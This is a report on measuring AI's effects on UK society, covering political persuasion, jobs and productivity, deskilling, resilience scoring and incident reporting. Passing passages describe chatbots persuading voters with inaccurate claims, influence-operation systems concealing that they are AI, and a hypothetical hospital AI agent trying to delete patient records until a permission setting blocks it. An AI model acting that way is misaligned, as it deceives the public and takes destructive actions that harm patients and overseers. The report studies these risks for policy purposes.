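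Current use suggests that few people would choose to debate politics with a chatbot. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that looking for information, writing and handling documents make up 89.5% of users' requests to AI on political subjects, which include public services and taxes. Someone who wants help with a benefits form, for example, isn't looking for a debate. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that 10% to 15% of people in recent US surveys use chatbots to learn about elections.

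People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may also differ from paid participants. In the experiments, the AI had its largest effect, an average of 15.2 points, on people who initially disagreed with it. In ordinary life, those people may be the least likely to keep talking to a chatbot run by a rival party.

Voters don't always choose to use AI, but it may still reach them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Surveys that ask people about their use of AI will miss these conversations if the systems hide that they are AI. ISD adds that journalists, election officials and campaigns use AI for research and writing, so people may be reading AI output without opening a chatbot.

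If two parties use equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same voters, their effects on average opinion might largely cancel out, but the inaccurate claims would not cancel out in the same way. A voter who talked to both chatbots could end up with the same opinion as before and a dozen new false beliefs, which a measure of opinion alone would miss.

Repeated conversations could strengthen the effect by building on one another, or weaken it if people learn to recognise the tactics and stop listening. In AISI's four-week companionship trial, the more engaging versions of the AI lost much of their advantage over time. But an emotional bond could make a user more willing to accept political advice. Neither of the political studies followed people through months of regular use.

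Trust in institutions changes more slowly and is harder to study. One research session did not detectably change it, but years of conflicting claims might. Trust could also fall without anyone being deceived. If people know that any caller might be a machine, some will stop believing real calls from their bank or the electoral office.

### Indicators for a whole population

Research on epistemic security covers how a society produces, shares and checks information, as well as what individuals believe. It suggests several indicators a government could track.

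| Quality | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Share of true and false statements that a random sample of people judges correctly, and how sure they are |
| Noticing manipulation | Share of fake messages that people reject, minus the share of real ones they reject |
| Correcting errors | Days until most people who saw a false claim know that it is false |
| Well-placed trust | Whether people trust accurate sources more than inaccurate ones |
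| Exposure | Share of people who have talked to an AI with instructions to persuade them |

The second indicator needs the subtraction because people can reject many fake messages just by being suspicious of all messages. Suppose people in two countries reject 80% of fake messages. In the first country, they also reject 20% of real ones, for a score of 60. In the second, they reject 70% of real ones, for a score of 10. A campaign that taught people to distrust everything might raise the number of fakes they caught while lowering this score.

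Researchers would have to combine surveys with records from campaigns and AI companies to measure exposure, since people often can't tell whether they are talking to a person or an AI. The speed of correction is the measure closest to coping capacity. Researchers could measure it after real events, such as the release of a forged recording of a candidate, if they had a panel of people ready to answer questions within hours.

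Measuring political knowledge is sensitive for a government because whoever chooses the survey statements can make one party's supporters look ignorant, and a ministry has an interest in which claims count as false. Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from think tanks with different political leanings, which reduces the risk of bias. Having an independent body choose the statements and publish them after each survey would reduce it further.

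AISI could build on its 2024 questionnaire, which asked how much people trusted newspapers, television, chatbots and other sources, and whether they had seen political content that they suspected was AI-generated. To measure whether people can detect such content, rather than just suspect it, a new version would need to show them real and fake examples. Asking the original questions again at the next general election would show how trust had changed, though not whether AI caused the change.

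## Measuring effects on work and skills

AI can put people out of work or leave those who keep their jobs unable to do them without it. AISI has published no direct measure of either effect. Its only published study of work tested whether a language model helps people do common workplace tasks better or faster.

### Labour's changing place in AISI's programme

In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) dropped its plan to model labour-market change as a risk and decided only to monitor it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December left out "more diffuse" economic effects.

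Unemployment fits the report's description, although the report did not name it. AISI can test how persuasive a model is soon after its release, but the model's effect on jobs depends on how many firms adopt it and whether their customers buy more.

However, the two kinds of effect are not clearly separate. Financial instability, one of AISI's priorities, also depends on how firms use AI and how markets respond. Diffuse effects can also be large. If every firm in the country hired slightly fewer people because of AI, no single firm would report a crisis, but thousands of school leavers might struggle to find work.

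In January 2026 the technology secretary launched the cross-government AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on the economy and jobs and advise on when new policies are needed (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). AISI published its pilot study with the unit five days later.

In June the government made the unit part of a new body, the AI Economics Institute (2026), which the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology run jointly. The economist Simon Johnson chairs it. The government modelled it on AISI, and it too provides evidence without setting policy. AISI had not announced a follow-up to the pilot on its blog by 26 October 2026. The new institute may continue the research, since it inherited the unit's work programme.

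### The productivity pilot

AISI's *AI and the future of work* recruited 500 people through Prolific, aiming for a representative sample of the UK workforce. It randomly assigned them to work either without AI or with a leading language model released in early 2025, which AISI did not name. Everyone received a short tutorial on the research platform.

The tasks came from O\*NET, the database that Stein used to classify agents' tools. O\*NET sorts general work activities into four categories: taking in information, producing work output, interacting with others, and mental processes. From each category, the researchers picked the activity that occurs in the most occupations. For each activity, they designed a realistic task that needed no specialist knowledge.

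AI graders marked the answers against a scoring guide for each task, and people marked some of the answers to check the AI grading. The researchers measured agreement between the human and AI graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

The researchers recorded each answer's quality score, the time it took, and the points per minute (score divided by time). Points per minute treats a score of 10 in five minutes as equal to a score of 20 in ten, though an employer who needs a complete report might prefer the higher score.

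| Task | Quality with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI | Grader agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change | 0.82 |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices, parts and equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change | 0.92 |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | 0.69 |
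| Interpreting the meaning of information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% | 0.84 |
| Average of all four | +25% | No clear change | +61% | |

A 25% gain in quality alone would have raised points per minute by about 25%. The 61% rise implies that people with AI also took roughly 22% less time on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only the interpretation task showed a clear time saving.

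AISI suggests that AI did not help with planning because the task was open-ended and asked for strategic proposals, but the results are weak evidence for this. The average quality gain across all four tasks was higher than the gain on either of the first two, so AI probably also improved quality on the planning and interpretation tasks, though the study was too small to confirm it. If each participant did one task, only about 125 people did each, split between two groups. The graders also agreed least about the planning task, and inconsistent marks make a real improvement harder to detect.

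AISI calls the results preliminary because the sample was small. The four activities occur in all 412 groups in the UK's classification of occupations, but AISI could not say whether the gains would make whole occupations much more productive. A surveyor's or nurse's job combines dozens of activities, and AI may speed up some of them while the slowest one still limits overall output.

The pilot also studied people using an AI assistant, whose model has since been outperformed by newer ones. AISI planned to add more activities and to test how well AI agents do the same tasks with minimal human input. Those tests would be more relevant to job losses, because an employer can replace a worker with AI only if the AI can do the work on its own.

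### From a faster task to a lost job

Suppose a firm has ten surveyors who each work 40 hours a week. A report on a house takes four hours, so together they write 100 a week. An AI tool then cuts the time per report by 20%, to 3.2 hours. The effect on the surveyors depends on how many reports customers want.

| Reports wanted each week | Hours of work needed | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 320 | 8 |
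| 125 | 400 | 10 |
| 140 | 448 | 11.2 |

If orders stay at 100, the firm can cut two jobs or give everyone a 32-hour week. To keep all ten surveyors fully employed, it needs 25% more orders. Lower prices might bring in some, but people rarely buy a house because surveys have become cheaper. A firm that makes advertising videos might find it easier to sell more.

In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) says that existing economic models rely on untested assumptions about such responses in demand and about how workers move between jobs. Small changes to these assumptions can greatly change the results.

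The example also assumes that the time saved goes into more reports, which may not happen. *ai net zero productivity in real office settings* quotes the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Most uses saved a little time, but the department found no evidence that this had improved productivity. Some tasks took longer, partly because staff did work they would not have done without the tool.

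When output per worker rises, a firm can reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) points out that the gains from AI are often largest for less experienced workers, which may let firms maintain or increase output with fewer new recruits. The people who lose out would then not appear in redundancy figures, because they were never hired.

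Higher productivity may not lead to higher pay. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports on a study of 25,000 workers in Denmark. AI users saved an average of 3% of their time, and workers received only 3% to 7% of the resulting productivity gains as higher pay. The study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. Chatbots were the main AI tools at the time, so the results may not apply to agents that do whole tasks.

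A productivity gain therefore provides little information about resilience. Neither a 5% nor a 50% gain in AISI's pilot would help predict whether a surveyor who lost her job could pay the rent while looking for another.

### What governments count

The most common official measure is exposure, or how much of a job AI could do or assist with. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70% of UK workers are in exposed occupations, compared with about 60% in the United States. Around half of the exposed UK workers are in roles where AI is more likely to help than replace them, partly because society may be unwilling to let AI work unsupervised.

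Exposure is different from adoption, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures by asking UK businesses whether they use AI. The assessment relied on the ONS survey from July 2025, in which about one in five firms used AI or planned to. The share was 36% among firms with at least 250 employees and 14% among those with five to nine. These figures are now well over a year old, and the survey does not show whether jobs changed at firms that adopted AI.

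To look for effects on employment, researchers compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones. The UK government's review includes several such comparisons:

- McKinsey found that UK job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, and by 21% in less exposed ones.
- Klein Teeselink found that adverts fell more in exposed UK occupations from about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but returned to their original level after around 20 months.
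- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed US occupations fell by 13%, while it held steady or grew in less exposed ones.

These patterns are consistent with AI reducing hiring, but higher interest rates could also produce them. US interest rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and especially hurt finance, information and professional services, which also use a lot of AI. Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of US occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions. In the UK, hospitality accounted for 53% of job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, although AI can do relatively little of its work.

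The government's view had changed little by November 2026. Andrew Western, answering for the Department for Work and Pensions in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". He added that the government was monitoring entry-level jobs and had given the AI Economics Institute £23 million.

Official data on entry-level jobs are limited. In response to a freedom of information request, ONS (2026) said it does not track how AI adoption relates to graduate employment. It does publish data on online job adverts by minimum experience required, an indirect measure of demand for beginners. Private data are often more current. In March 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, put UK job adverts at about 27% below their pre-pandemic level. It saw few signs that job losses were accelerating, and said employers also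 faced higher energy costs because of the war in Iran.

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks employment, vacancies and pay. It also publishes results from a survey of people who lost their jobs, normally held every two years, covering whether they have found work and what they now earn. This survey comes closer to measuring resilience than the exposure indices do, though it is not specific to AI.

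Australia has gone further than most countries in combining data sources to monitor AI's effects. *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026), from the country's employment department (DEWR), set up a monitoring framework that uses both a labour force survey and vacancy data.

### Measuring how well workers recover

In January 2026 a UK government assessment proposed six groups of indicators: AI capabilities, the spread of AI, changes to jobs, differences between regions and groups of people, the wider economy, and new kinds of work. AISI's tests would contribute to the first group. The assessment listed how quickly workers can move to new roles as a gap in the evidence, but none of its example indicators measures this.

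To measure resilience, a government would need to follow people after AI has changed or removed their work.

| Quality | Possible indicator | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Re-employment | Median number of weeks until a displaced worker finds a job, and pay compared with the old job | People who give up looking may drop out of the figures |
| Retraining | Share of people who start a course and work in the new occupation a year later | Courses may select people who would have found work anyway |
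| Income protection | Share of lost pay that benefits and redundancy payments replace, and for how long | An average can hide people who qualify for nothing |
| Openings for new entrants | Adverts that require no experience, per person looking for a first job | Some adverts never lead to a hire |

The government's published targets mostly concern training. For example, it aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and it offers every adult free courses. Attendance figures would show whether it had met that target, but not whether laid-off workers who took the courses found jobs afterwards.

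The AI Economics Institute could get better data. It plans to explore access to records from the tax authority, HMRC, and more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI. If researchers could link the two sources, they could see which companies adopted AI, how many people left, and how many months passed before those people were on a payroll again. They would still need to compare these companies with similar ones that had not adopted AI, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

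Payroll records leave out self-employed people, including the many writers and translators who freelance. This is a serious gap because, according to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found early evidence that junior positions in writing and translation are most at risk. Covering freelancers would require surveys or tax returns.

AI companies could help identify which work people hand over to AI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in a joint statement with the government to "share insights about AI use and adoption". This goes further than the published terms of AISI's agreements, which do not explicitly promise usage data. But "insights" could mean summaries that the companies have chosen, and the AI Economics Institute notes that each company has only a partial view.

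### Losing skills through reliance on AI

Fallback capacity depends on staff keeping their skills. Experienced workers may lose skills through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling, and new recruits who have always used AI may never learn them.

Some recent experiments have tested how people perform after losing access to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which 85 people worked on reading comprehension problems with an AI assistant and 83 worked without one. Both groups did the last three problems unaided. The group that had used AI solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the other group. The AI group also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments in the same paper found a similar pattern.

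This is good evidence of immediate harm but weaker evidence of lost skill. Participants took the test soon after losing the assistant, so some may have been frustrated or out of the habit of trying. A second test a week later would help distinguish a brief drop in effort from a lasting drop in ability.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and let people ask for AI help in the second of three phases. In the third phase, without AI, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Some of this gap of about 11% may exist because people who found the puzzles harder were more likely to ask for help. People's results with AI also overestimated how well they would do alone, so an employer who looked only at everyday output could miss a loss of skill.

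The effect also depends on how people use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback encouraging people to reflect on their use of an AI assistant led them to leave less of the thinking to it. The paper also cites research in which assistants that asked guiding questions instead of giving answers prevented the later drop in performance. Hours of use would therefore be a poor indicator of skill loss, as they are of emotional dependence.

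AI can also help people do work they have not trained for. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those with AI did better on data science tasks than those without. Better performance is useful to an employer, but finding out whether the consultants had learned any data science would require testing them without AI.

### Evidence from hospitals

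The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the study looked only at procedures the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

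A fall of that size could mean missed cancers, but the cause is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, though one would expect a loss of skill to reduce it. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it.

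*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a stronger design for testing such effects at work. An employer would introduce an AI checking tool to different teams in a random order, so that at any time some teams had used it for longer than others. Researchers would then compare the teams on similar cases in controlled tests without the tool. If skills were fading, the teams that had used the tool longest should do worst. Because the order was random, differences between patients or seasons would be unlikely to explain the result. The researchers could also give randomly chosen teams extra practice to see whether it prevented the decline.

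### Who tracks skill loss

No state AI institute appears to publish regular measurements of skills lost to AI. AISI had not written about the subject on its blog by late October 2026, although one of its grants supports research on how automation affects operators' skills. The AI Economics Institute mentions faster learning as a possible benefit of AI but does not list skill loss among its priority questions. DSIT's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2026) measures shortages of AI skills, so it would not detect a decline in skills that people had before AI.

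*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers could fill this gap with existing methods, but its own data do not isolate AI's effect. Students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it, and the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. A national measure would need to test workers without AI every year, using comparable tests and starting before AI had taken over the task.

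BT and EDF are among the companies that have agreed to share workplace data with the AI Economics Institute. They operate in telecoms and energy, where AISI is most concerned about critical overreliance. If they also agreed to introduce new AI tools in a random order and test staff without the tools, the government could learn whether their engineers were losing skills before an outage forced them to work without AI.

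## Scoring a country's capacity to cope and adapt

How well a country would deal with a serious incident depends partly on conditions such as the number of spare hospital beds and of people who can repair hacked computers. Surveys of chatbot users and tests of workers' skills don't measure these conditions, since each covers one effect of AI. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues presented at a machine learning workshop in 2025, is a method for assessing them country by country.

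Rebecca Anselmetti is the co-author from AISI. Milan Gandhi is at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Peter Cihon and Owen Larter contributed while at GitHub and Microsoft. The paper gives its authors' own views, so the framework is not an official AISI method. The framework responds to what other researchers had called a "context gap", because people who evaluated AI usually examined the technical system and rarely the society around it.

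### From a concept to a number

Researchers who use the framework define the quality they want to assess, choose indicators that stand in for it, and look for data on each indicator.

One indicator of a country's capacity to cope with cyberattacks is its number of cybersecurity professionals, because soon after an attack the country needs people who can remove the intruder and restore the computers. Gandhi and colleagues used the number of software developers on GitHub as a substitute in their test case, Australia.

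| Part of the framework | Risk | Example of an indicator | Data used for Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Cyber | How often attacks hit businesses | OECD data on businesses |
| Vulnerability | Chemical and biological | Hospital beds per person | National hospital statistics |
| Coping capacity | Cyber | Number of cybersecurity professionals | Count of developers on GitHub |
| Coping capacity | Chemical and biological | Stockpiles of medicines and other supplies | Global Health Security Index |
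| Adaptive capacity | Cyber | Use of recommended security practices | Government report on its own agencies |
| Adaptive capacity | Chemical and biological | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Global Health Security Index |

Coping capacity for chemical and biological risks also includes emergency plans, disease surveillance and training for first responders. For cyber risks, it includes incident tracking and how quickly organisations install security fixes. Adaptive capacity also includes teaching the public basic precautions.

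Some researchers treat a society's ability to transform itself as a separate capacity, but Gandhi and colleagues include it in adaptive capacity. Their examples include AI systems that give early warning of disease outbreaks and AI tools that find weaknesses in government software.

The data can come from statistics, questionnaires for local officials or outside experts, or a mixture. Officials may know about unpublished plans, but they have a reason to score their own departments generously. Published statistics are easier to check and compare, though they may be several years old.

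The framework covers cyber, chemical and biological attacks because the International AI Safety Report highlights them and AI developers already test whether their models could assist with them. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI but found that researchers had not yet defined it well enough. They suggest later versions could cover overreliance, emotional dependence, lost skills and AI failures in financial markets. Until then, the framework barely covers most of the priorities of AISI's Societal Resilience Team.

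### The Australian case

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. Australia was therefore a fairly easy test, yet they still had trouble finding recent figures.

| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.50 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
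| Businesses with at least 10 employees hit by cyberattacks | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| Businesses that take preventive cybersecurity measures | 70% | None given |
| Government entities that met required cyber practices in 2024 | 15% | None given |
| Disease surveillance and reporting score | 82.2% | 2nd in the world |
| Health supply chain score, including stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |

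The last two rows come from the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their preparedness for disease outbreaks. Gandhi and colleagues found it useful because its publishers report a separate score for each part. The researchers found no comparable index for cybersecurity.

Infant mortality is a proxy for the general health of the population. Australia does better than average on it, but has barely half the average number of hospital beds. Part of the gap in beds may be because the Australian and OECD figures come from different sources and years.

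The cyber results also conflict. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put Australia in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index. In the same year, only 15% of Australian government entities met the cyber practices the government required. A country can have good laws, a national strategy and a respected response centre while most of its agencies fail to follow the rules. The 15% figure would be a better guide than the index to how many poorly defended agencies attackers would find if they used AI to search for them.

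The evidence on chemical and biological emergencies shows a similar gap between plans and practice. Gandhi and colleagues had the AI model Claude grade Australia's national health response plan against a NATO standard, and the plan received a B−. But in a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had held training for chemical or biological incidents in the previous 12 months. Unlike the grade, which reflects the quality of a document, the survey recorded what staff had done, though six hospitals are far too few to represent a country.

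Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia could improve its health stockpiles and supply chains, screening of chemical and biological purchases, emergency training, government agencies' cyber practices, and cyber workforce. Most of these improvements would help whether or not an attacker used AI, which makes them easier to justify while AI's risks remain uncertain.

The framework is less useful for assessing another weakness the paper describes, dependence on foreign technology. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the American company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost the country more than A$1 billion. Gandhi and colleagues cite this as a sign of how AI failures might spread through a country with that dependence. However, they measure Australia's digital reliance by the share of people who use the internet, 97.1%. Two countries could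 have the same share even if one used dozens of software suppliers and the other relied on three.

### Why there is no total score

The framework allows for a total score or a label such as "high readiness", but Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia neither. They describe the case as an exploratory exercise to find out what data exist and what practical problems arise. They also note that weights are hard to choose when there is little data on past shocks.

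A calculation with two of the Australian figures illustrates the difficulty. It is an illustration only and does not come from the paper. Suppose 1 represents the OECD average and higher scores are better:

Hospital beds: 2.50 / 4.6 = 0.54

Infant mortality: 4.0 / 3.2 = 1.25

The second fraction is inverted because a lower death rate is better. The overall score depends on how much weight each indicator has.

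| Weight of hospital beds | Weight of infant mortality | Combined score | Compared with the OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | 0.90 | Below |
| One quarter | Three quarters | 1.07 | Above |

Australia falls below average whenever hospital beds count for more than about 35% of the score. There is no statistical rule for choosing this weight, which depends on the kind of emergency. Free beds would matter a great deal after a chemical attack that injured hundreds of people in one night, but the population's general health might matter more in an epidemic that lasted months.

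The score also depends on how the indicators are combined. With a weighted average, good health can make up for a shortage of hospital beds. Multiplying the scores, as INFORM does, penalises uneven results more heavily. With equal weights, multiplying gives Australia 0.82 instead of 0.90.

Flood researchers can check which indicators predicted the damage in past floods and adjust each indicator's weight accordingly. Too few serious AI incidents have occurred to do the same for AI, so any weights would mainly reflect the judgement of whoever chose them.

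A total can also count the same thing twice. The paper lists Australia's perfect score for communicating risks to the public under both coping capacity and adaptive capacity. This is harmless in a table of separate results, but a total would give risk communication twice the intended weight.

Gandhi and colleagues were therefore right to leave the results separate. A health minister can act on a shortage of stockpiles, but she could not use a national score of 0.90 to decide what to buy. Separate results do, however, make it harder to compare countries or to see whether one is improving overall.

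### Weak proxies

Australia had 1.8 million developers on GitHub in 2025, about one for every 15 residents. This number includes people who build websites or write code as a hobby, most of whom have probably never responded to a cyberattack. It also leaves out some security specialists, because they don't use GitHub. Gandhi and colleagues rank Australia 19th in the world, but the ranking is hard to interpret because a populous country can have many developers and still be short of them.

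GitHub data are useful because they cover many countries and anyone can use them. Gandhi and colleagues say that their choice of indicators is only indicative and that future work should give the reasons and evidence for each one. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a government shouldn't use the GitHub figure to decide whether it has enough security staff. It could instead ask hospitals and power companies how many qualified people they could call on within an hour and how many security jobs they can't fill.

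Australia's figure for cyberattacks on businesses, 30.5%, could be high because criminals attack Australian businesses more often or because those businesses are better at noticing attacks. If the second explanation is right, Australia scores worse on this indicator for something that makes it safer.

Some indicators also give the same score to every country that reaches a threshold. Australia scored 100% for its epidemiology workforce because it had at least one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. A country with ten times as many would get the same score, and the paper doesn't establish that one per 200,000 would be enough in a large outbreak.

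### Missing baselines

Gandhi and colleagues say their main practical difficulty was the lack of a baseline. They had not defined how resilient a country should be or collected the same data for other countries, so they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough.

Existing rankings solve only part of this problem, because a country can rank near the top and still be poorly prepared if nearly every other country is too. Australia had the second-highest score in the world for oversight of risky biological research, but that score was only 50%. According to the same index, Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA before filling them.

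The 15% figure for government entities is easier to interpret because the government had decided which practices its agencies needed. The other 85% fell short of that baseline. Other indicators could work the same way. A health ministry might decide that every major hospital should be able to treat, within two hours, 50 people exposed to a toxic chemical, then count the hospitals that managed it in an exercise. The target could be wrong, but the public would know what the government was aiming for.

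A country can also compare itself with its own past. The Australian assessment covers a single point in time, but Gandhi and colleagues suggest later versions could track changes. This would be especially useful for AI, because preparation that was adequate for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

### Who should choose the indicators

Gandhi and colleagues discuss the work of Berman and other researchers, who object to attempts to list all of AI's possible effects on society because such lists make it easy to trade one harm against another as if they were separate and comparable. These critics add that AI developers tend to end up deciding which harms matter, even though this is a question of values on which affected communities should have a say.

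Gandhi and colleagues reply that their framework isn't a complete list of AI's effects, but that they take the criticism seriously. They suggest that affected communities should help decide which risks the framework covers and prioritizes, and that its developers should be accountable to those communities. The paper doesn't explain how this would work.

Who chooses the indicators could make a difference. People in a remote town might care more about the time it takes to reach a hospital than about the national number of beds, which could rise even as their local hospital closed. But most residents can't judge whether a particular cyber practice would stop an attack. Residents could therefore choose the outcomes that matter, such as access to emergency care during a cyberattack, and specialists could choose indicators that track them.

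Governments and companies also have a stake in which indicators are chosen. A ministry may prefer indicators on which it already does well. Since Gandhi and colleagues want AI developers to use the results when planning safeguards, a developer might favour indicators that make a country look ready for its product. It would be safer for an independent statistics office to publish the final results.

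### What the UK has recorded about its own readiness

Institutional capacity is the ability of public bodies to act when they need to, which requires staff, legal powers, information and practice. In a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the example of early laws to protect children in factories, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them (Narayan, 2026). In 1833 the government appointed its first factory inspectors, four people responsible for thousands of mills.

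Likewise, a law or plan for AI incidents will do little until enough people can carry it out. The government announced several initiatives that day but gave measured results for only one.

*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), reports that the two pilots of AI for government cyber defence addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (collections of software code) across 18 departments. The government is now extending the programme. Gandhi and colleagues include this kind of AI-assisted defence in adaptive capacity.

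The result averages about two and a half vulnerabilities per repository. The statement does not give their severity, how long the repairs took or how many weaknesses remain. A high count could reflect bad software, a thorough search, or both. The count also concerns only how easily an attacker could get in, so it doesn't show how well a department would manage after a successful attack.

Preparations for incidents involving AI agents are less advanced. Narayan said that he was setting out action to "establish a specialist capability" to respond to major incidents, but the details he gave described only "first steps" towards a response plan. The Cabinet Office warned that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise and capabilities.

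The government was considering near-miss reporting as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Months earlier, on 5 February, opposition politician Ben Spencer had proposed a related addition to the incident reports that regulated organisations would have to submit (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The reports would state whether an incident involved a new type of failure in a machine learning system, even if somebody had prevented the harm.

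Spencer's wording covered only failures "not previously observed in the relevant sector". Suppose a hospital's AI agent tries to delete patient records and a permission setting blocks it. The first hospital where this happened would report it as a new type of failure. The tenth might not report it, even though ten cases would be much stronger evidence than one that the product is dangerous.

On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Industry consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules made under the main law) were to follow. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill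 on 24 November. The bill would also give technology providers more duties to tell customers about significant incidents.

Once reporting begins, the number of reported near misses will probably rise as staff learn to recognise them. A hospital that reports 20 may be safer than one that reports none, so the government should not treat a higher number as a sign of failure. What organisations do with the reports is a better measure of adaptive capacity.

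| Subject | Position in October and November 2026 | A result that would show capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in government software | 1,352 addressed in pilots, wider programme announced | Share of dangerous weaknesses that departments repair within a week |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Response plans in development | Time taken in an exercise to trace the agents, stop them and restore services |
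| Near misses | Reporting under consideration, detailed rules to follow | Share of reported causes that organisations correct before they recur |

### How national risk documents treat AI

The UK divides national risks into acute and chronic risks. Acute risks are events severe enough to require an emergency response, and the National Risk Register is the main assessment of them. Chronic risks are longer-term challenges that gradually damage the economy, communities or national security. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of these, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence".

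Several of the others overlap with the effects of AI that AISI studies, such as fraud, disinformation, reliance on digital platforms and skills shortages. The analysis also includes the dominance of global technology companies. The CrowdStrike failure exposed Australia's dependence on such companies.

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science considered conventional estimates of probability and impact less suitable for chronic risks, which last for years and affect many systems at once. They reviewed published evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They describe the resulting document as a snapshot and say it does not predict the future.

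It also explains how organisations can run their own workshops. Participants combine several risks, write short scenarios and work out the consequences over periods that can extend to 20 years or more. In one example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies try to hire more security staff, but there aren't enough skilled workers, so many companies remain exposed. Participants then choose their three most important responses and consider how to measure success.

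A workshop like this could reveal that a hospital has no plan for losing its security contractor, but it would not show how long the hospital could operate without the contractor. The analysis lists possible ways to reduce each risk, with a warning that they may not represent current government policy, so readers can't treat the list as a record of what the country has in place.

The division between chronic and acute risks also fits AI imperfectly. The use of AI agents is growing gradually, but if those agents suddenly shut down services at several hospitals, that would be an acute emergency. The analysis allows for this by stating that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. Planners would still need evidence of both how dependence on agents is changing from year to year and how quickly emergency services could respond to a sudden failure.

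In July 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios that officials can use to look for weaknesses in proposed policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). A department might discover, for example, that its plan to retrain workers makes sense only if AI improves slowly. That is useful to know before spending the money, but it tests the plan's assumptions, not the training system.

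In the same month, the UK Government (2026) reported on the first year of its Resilience Action Plan. It had published a transport resilience strategy, launched a Supply Chains Centre and asked for views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the law behind the national system for responding to emergencies. These actions alone do not show greater resilience, since a new centre may or may not make supplies more reliable. According to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026), the report warned that frontier AI had made cyberattacks faster and larger. In response, the government promised a National Cyber Action Plan, which Narayan still described as "upcoming" in October.

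### Exercises and outside checks

Exercises can show whether an emergency plan works. Organisations often have detailed plans that nobody has tried from start to finish, and they discover the gaps only when a supplier doesn't answer the phone or two departments each expect the other to take charge. Testing how well operators of critical infrastructure manage without AI would reveal some of these problems. The government would also need to test its own part, such as deciding who has the authority to shut down an AI service that thousands of organisations use.

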